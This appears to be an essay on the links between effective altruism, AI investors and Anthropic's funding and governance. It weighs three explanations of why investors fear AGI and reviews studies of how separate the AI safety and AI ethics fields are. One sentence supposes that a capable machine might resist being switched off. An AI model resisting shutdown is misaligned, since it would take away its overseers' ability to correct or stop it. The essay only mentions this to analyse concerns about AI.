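The investors gained little formal control. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a class of shares without ordinary votes, held mainly by "strategic business partners". The founders have their 50.1%. A Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, elects most of the directors. The trust is meant to keep the company balancing profit against its stated mission, the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who read the whole filing, says that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust. He thinks the trust looks like a sensible corporate supervisor but focuses too little on AI safety.

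But a company can have influence without formal votes, as Microsoft's part in OpenAI's 2023 crisis showed. Anthropic has promised to buy roughly $800 billion of computing power, by Mowshowitz's count, including more than $100 billion from Amazon. If it slowed down for safety, it would still owe that money and have less revenue to pay it. It has several suppliers, though, and had $131 billion in hand before the listing, so its position is stronger than OpenAI's was in 2023.

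The early investors could hope that Anthropic would be a more careful developer of AGI and that it would earn them profits to give away. Amazon and Google made those profits possible on a scale nobody could reasonably have expected in 2021. Without money like theirs, Anthropic could not have trained the models that made its shares so valuable, and the investors would have very little profit to give away.

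Their effect on the first is harder to judge. A laboratory with $704 million could have studied the safety of AI systems for years, but it couldn't have kept up with OpenAI and Google, and its example would have had little influence on them. To keep up, Anthropic now has to behave much like its competitors. In 2021 it expected to "concentrate on research in the immediate term". Mowshowitz finds that the 2026 filing mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down what the company would sacrifice for safety.

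The later investors are only partly to blame for this, because the founders always intended to build more capable systems, and competition would have pushed them to hurry whoever supplied the money. But according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's central business plan is now recursive self-improvement, and the company says it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't succeed. Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first funding round, wants governments to stop that process.

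## Three explanations of the link between the movement and the investors

Effective altruists and several technology investors came to believe that AGI was dangerous when most AI researchers dismissed the danger. One explanation is that the movement's institutions spread the belief to wealthy people. Another is that the movement and the investors both took it from earlier thinkers. The most hostile explanation is that investors like the belief because it makes their power look like a duty.

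These explanations lead to different predictions about who would give money, what they would fund and who would later leave.

| Explanation | Who would give | To what | Who would leave | Evidence that would favour it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The movement spread the belief | People who met effective altruists before they feared AGI | Whatever the movement ranks highest, including malaria nets | People who stop trusting its rankings or its members | The investor had no strong view on AGI until effective altruists persuaded him |
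| Both took it from an older source | People who had read Yudkowsky, Bostrom or earlier futurists | AI, but also longer lives, brain implants and space settlement | People who still expect AGI but disagree about the danger | He feared AGI first and pays for other futuristic projects |
| The belief suits the investors | People who own AI companies or hope to | Causes that improve their image or hold back competitors | Anyone whose profits are at risk from safety rules | He abandons the belief, or ignores what follows from it, when it would cost him money |

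More than one explanation can apply to the same person. Elon Musk learned from Demis Hassabis to fear AGI, gave $10 million to an institute that Jaan Tallinn had co-founded, and later started an AI company that would profit if people trusted him to make AI safe.

### Did the movement spread the belief?

Shazeda Ahmed, who studies the politics of AI at the University of California, Los Angeles, investigated the movement's institutions with colleagues from Princeton. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), they argue that effective altruists, longtermists and people who study existential risk have merged into an "epistemic community", a group that shares values and methods of producing knowledge. They examined four of its activities: online forums and careers advice, forecasts of AI progress, safety research, and prize competitions.

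The paper begins with an imaginary computer science student who joins a university group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and decides to work on the risks from AI. The student takes a job building language models and spends free time reading safety papers on the community's forums. These activities reinforce one another, because a forecast that AGI is close makes a career in safety look urgent, and some of the people who choose that career write the next papers and forecasts.

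Ahmed began the study in 2022 because she thought Sam Bankman-Fried's money would give this small community much more influence. She told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that some computer science professors used Future Fund grants to take a semester off teaching without looking into the money's purpose. She had also met people who disagreed with some of the movement's ideas but enjoyed its members' company. On the forums, she and her colleagues saw people suggest leaving out a project's links to effective altruism, which makes the movement's influence hard for outsiders to measure.

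A survey supports her account of how people enter the field. *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, a post on the movement's forum, reports the main influences that 329 people listed in 2023. A quarter named a university group, 20% named 80,000 Hours and 12% named the movement's conferences. Yudkowsky's writing came next, with 11%, and 4% named Bostrom's.

But few if any of those 329 people can have been billionaires. Among the investors, this explanation fits Cari Tuna best, whose staff persuaded her, and probably Bankman-Fried. It doesn't fit Tallinn, Musk or Sam Altman, who were worried about AGI before they had much to do with effective altruists. Investors also influenced the movement, since Tallinn's money helped build several of the institutions that later recruited other people.

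### How separate is AI safety from AI ethics?

If AI safety researchers learn mainly from one another, they should have little to do with other people who study the harms of AI. The obvious comparison is with AI ethics, which studies present problems such as biased algorithms and who is responsible for them.

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how often AI safety and AI ethics researchers write papers together. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, then used keywords and a language model, in that order, to pick out 6,442 on safety or ethics. Of these, 2,874 were purely on safety, 2,959 were purely on ethics, and only 609 used keywords from both.

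Among authors with at least two of these papers, 83.1% of collaborations were between people in the same field. If people in two groups of similar size chose their co-authors at random, the figure would be about 50%.

The real separation is probably smaller than this suggests. About half the authors in the network (2,328 of 4,564) had used terms from both fields. Roytburg and Miller also give separate figures of 73.5% for safety researchers and 68.2% for ethics researchers. Together these produce exactly the headline figure of 83.1% if the calculation has no category for mixed authors, so it seems to have left them out or assigned each to one side. Either way, the headline figure doesn't show that many people work on both subjects.

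The connection between the two fields runs through a small number of authors, mostly because a few researchers in any field write with a great many others. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest paths between the fields, which Roytburg and Miller take as a sign that the connection is fragile. But when they shuffled the "safety" and "ethics" labels at random, the figure was still 53%. There is better evidence that fewer pairs of authors from opposite fields can reach each other through a chain of five collaborations. Only 16.9% can, compared with 21.5% when the labels are random.

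The gap is therefore real, but the data can't show that effective altruism caused it. The study didn't record who funded the authors. It also left out preprints, company reports and forum posts, where a lot of safety research appears.

Training may explain part of the gap. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 93 researchers in safety and ethics and interviewed 17. Most agreed that studying people directly, such as through experiments or interviews, produces useful evidence about AI's harms. But technical researchers valued such studies less and collaborated less with other disciplines. Computer scientists and sociologists would probably differ about this even if effective altruists had never funded either group. The survey may understate the divide, because it recruited mainly through a conference that brings the two sides together.

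Separation matters more if nobody outside the community checks its work. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual ecosystem and may have lost some of the strengths of universities. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, examined ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, audit or outside test of its main claim, though nine discussed their limitations in some depth. This was a pilot in which one person judged all the papers, with no comparison group from the rest of AI, so it shows that outside checks are uncommon in AI safety but not that they are less common there than elsewhere in AI.

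### Did both take it from an older source?

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for her work on algorithmic bias, and Émile Torres, a philosopher who used to be a longtermist, trace the pursuit of AGI to seven related ideologies. They call these "TESCREAL", after the initials. Torres explains each of them in Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* (2023):

- **Transhumanism** is the project of using technology to give people abilities far beyond the human range, such as indefinitely long lives.
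- **Extropianism** was the first organised transhumanist movement, which began in the late 1980s.
- **Singularitarianism** is the belief that a sudden acceleration in technology, perhaps from AI that improves itself, will transform the world.
- **Cosmism**, in its modern form, looks forward to people merging with machines and spreading through the universe.
- **Rationalism** here means the ideas of the rationalist community.
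- **Effective altruism** and **longtermism** are the most recent additions.

The historical part of the argument is strong. Bostrom and Yudkowsky took part in the Extropian movement before becoming the leading writers on superintelligence. Bostrom's institute at Oxford shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism for years. Ben Goertzel, who popularised the term "artificial general intelligence", also wrote *A Cosmist Manifesto*.

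Torres uses this history to explain why anyone tried to build AGI. Google and Microsoft paid for it because they expected profits, but Torres told Hendrix that profit is at most half the explanation. Torres says Hassabis and his co-founder Shane Legg started DeepMind because they had learned from this circle that superintelligence would be a turning point in history. If so, even Musk got his fear of AI from the same source as Tallinn, through Hassabis.

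The investors' other projects help test these explanations. Altman put $180 million into Retro Biosciences, which is trying to extend human life, and joined the waiting list of Nectome, which aims to preserve brains so that they can later be uploaded to a computer. Musk started Neuralink to connect brains to machines. Neither man needed effective altruism to become interested in these technologies, and the movement doesn't usually recommend them to donors. Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, who came to AI through the movement, have instead funded malaria nets and better conditions for farm animals.

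An older source also explains why some people share the investors' expectations but dislike effective altruism. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who wants AI to develop faster, called himself a "TESCREAList" on his Twitter profile for a while. Peter Thiel stopped supporting Yudkowsky's side but still wanted faster technological progress.

#### The claim about eugenics

Gebru and Torres also argue that the ideologies descend from eugenics, the attempt to improve humanity by controlling who has children. The title of their 2024 paper, which Gebru's research institute, DAIR, presents on its web page *The TESCREAL Bundle*, mentions both eugenics and the promise of utopia. In Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Gebru said she had expected a subtle connection and was surprised to find "a direct link to eugenics."

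Their main evidence is that Julian Huxley, an early transhumanist, was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. They regard transhumanism as "liberal eugenics", in which people choose enhancements for themselves instead of the state deciding who may reproduce. Torres also cites a racist email that Bostrom sent to an Extropian mailing list, and a passage in which he worried that less intellectually talented people might have more children. Bostrom apologised for using a racial slur in the email but, according to Torres, didn't withdraw its claim about race and intelligence.

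This is good evidence that some influential people in this circle held eugenic ideas, but a much weaker explanation of why investors fear AGI. The argument that a capable machine might resist being switched off doesn't depend on any view about human breeding.

Musk comes closest of the investors to sharing Bostrom's worry, but he complains that people have too few children overall, not that the wrong people have them. Moskovitz and Tuna's giving shows no similar concern.

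#### Guilt by association

*The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan's essay in *Asterisk*, a magazine with ties to effective altruism, is the best-known reply. Brennan accepts that people in Silicon Valley share assumptions they rarely notice, such as that human minds aren't unique and that AI will strongly influence the future, but argues that people who share the assumptions behind a debate can still disagree. In the same way, a medieval peasant might think Republicans and Democrats were very similar because both believe in elections.

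Torres counts anyone linked to more than one of the ideologies as a "TESCREAList". This definition includes Yudkowsky, who wants to stop AI development, and Andreessen, who thinks slowing it down is wrong. It could also include a donor who buys malaria nets, accepts longtermism and has no interest in becoming posthuman. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, has joked that he is apparently great friends with cosmists but has never met one.

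Torres says the disagreement is mainly about how likely AGI is to kill everyone. But an investor's estimate of that probability largely determines whether they fund safety research or fight regulation. The older ideas can explain why Yudkowsky and Andreessen both think AGI matters, but not why they want opposite things.

Torres also argues that the ideologies are dangerous because of what their thought experiments permit. Yudkowsky once argued that it would be better to torture one person for fifty years than to let an unimaginably large number of people each suffer a tiny irritation in the eye. Brennan replies that moral philosophers routinely discuss repugnant choices to test their principles, and that 80,000 Hours advises people against taking harmful jobs. Brennan thinks the dispute over existential risk is really about facts, because anyone who expected AI to cause human extinction within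 thirty years would want to prevent it, whatever they thought about the distant future.

That is a good answer to most of Torres's examples. But Brennan concedes that effective altruists, unusually, act on philosophy outside the classroom, which can be dangerous. Bankman-Fried's appetite for risk is the obvious example. He is one person, but he was once among the movement's richest donors.

The papers by Gebru and Torres and by Ahmed appeared in the same special issue of the journal *First Monday*. Its editors told Hendrix that the papers had struggled to find a publisher, partly because reviewers elsewhere disliked direct criticism of their community. The contributors therefore reviewed one another's work. This helped get unpopular arguments published, but it is awkward for a criticism of insularity to be reviewed by fellow contributors.

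### Does the belief suit the investors?

Karen Hao argues in *Gods and Demons* that people who fear AGI and people who want it sooner are "preaching from the same bible." In her view, both treat AGI as close to inevitable and claim the moral authority to control its development themselves. She thinks effective altruism appealed to Silicon Valley because it combined doing good with rigorous logic and an enthusiasm for capitalism.

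People find arguments more convincing when they like the conclusion. Altman's case for founding OpenAI, for example, was that somebody responsible should build AGI first. A founder who accepts this argument can seek money and power while sincerely believing that he is protecting humanity.

Hao's point about control applies less well to people who want development to stop. A ban on training new models would take the decision to train them away from the laboratories, including those run by people who fear AGI. It might give power to governments instead, as Thiel complains, but an investor in a private AI company would hardly want that.

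Some AI ethics researchers make the related criticism that money and attention spent on unlikely catastrophes are not available for people whom AI already harms. Roytburg and Miller call this the "distraction argument". Critics of the AI fellowships in Washington made the same complaint. But this kind of distraction would be a risky way to protect AI companies, because politicians who feared extinction might require licenses for the companies' best models or ban them.

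#### "Moral laundering"

On 5 December 2026, the economist Elizabeth Scharpf renewed the attack in *How Silicon Valley uses 'effective altruism' for moral laundering* (Scharpf, 2026). Scharpf, who founded a business that makes affordable sanitary pads from banana fibre in Rwanda, accuses the technology industry of taking credit for other people's work and using it to excuse reckless moneymaking.

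She is right that effective altruists didn't invent cost-effective charity. The economists Michael Kremer, Esther Duflo and Abhijit Banerjee were already using randomised trials to find out which programmes helped poor people, an approach that won them a Nobel Prize in 2019. The movement's early charity evaluators relied heavily on such research. But using good evidence isn't laundering, and randomised trials can't be used to study human extinction, so the history of development economics doesn't explain why investors fear AGI.

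Scharpf's examples of moral cover are mixed. She writes that Bankman-Fried used effective altruism to justify a fraudulent business. He certainly used it to justify getting rich, but the evidence that he used it to justify fraud is weak. She also complains that Anthropic sold shares after giving more than 90 pages of warnings about its technology. Companies that go public have to disclose their risks. Most of those pages were probably about dangers other than existential risk, since Zvi Mowshowitz found only a brief discussion of it in the filing.

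Scharpf also gives an example that weakens her case. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons when the Pentagon demanded it, while OpenAI quickly signed up. A company that wanted only money and influence would have had good reason to agree.

Defenders of the movement can point to its donations. Brennan notes that its large funders support people alive today as well as future generations, and that some members who work on preventing pandemics still donate a fifth of their salaries to buy malaria nets. This answers the charge that the altruism is empty, since a net protects a child whatever the donor's motives. It doesn't settle whether donors are laundering their reputations, because donations that do real good improve a reputation more than those that don't.

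#### When belief and profit conflict

The best test is what investors do when their beliefs would cost them money. Tallinn wants a halt to training, which would threaten the value of his stake in Anthropic. He and Moskovitz both fund PauseAI, which campaigns for a similar halt. Investors who cared only about profit would have no reason to support one.

A sceptic could reply that these gestures put little of the investors' money at risk. Tallinn's 2026 grant to PauseAI was less than 0.01% of his stake in Anthropic, and a halt looks unlikely, so he could call for one, improve his reputation and keep his shares. But PauseAI is trying to make a halt more likely, and Tallinn began funding work on the danger when it gave him no obvious commercial advantage. Moskovitz and Tuna have provided stronger evidence by giving up the profits on their Anthropic shares.

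The self-interest explanation fits Musk better, because his remedies for the danger of AI have tended to put him or his companies in charge. But both he and Altman were afraid of AI before they had laboratories to promote, so self-interest is a poor explanation of why they began to worry, though it can explain much of what they later did about AGI.
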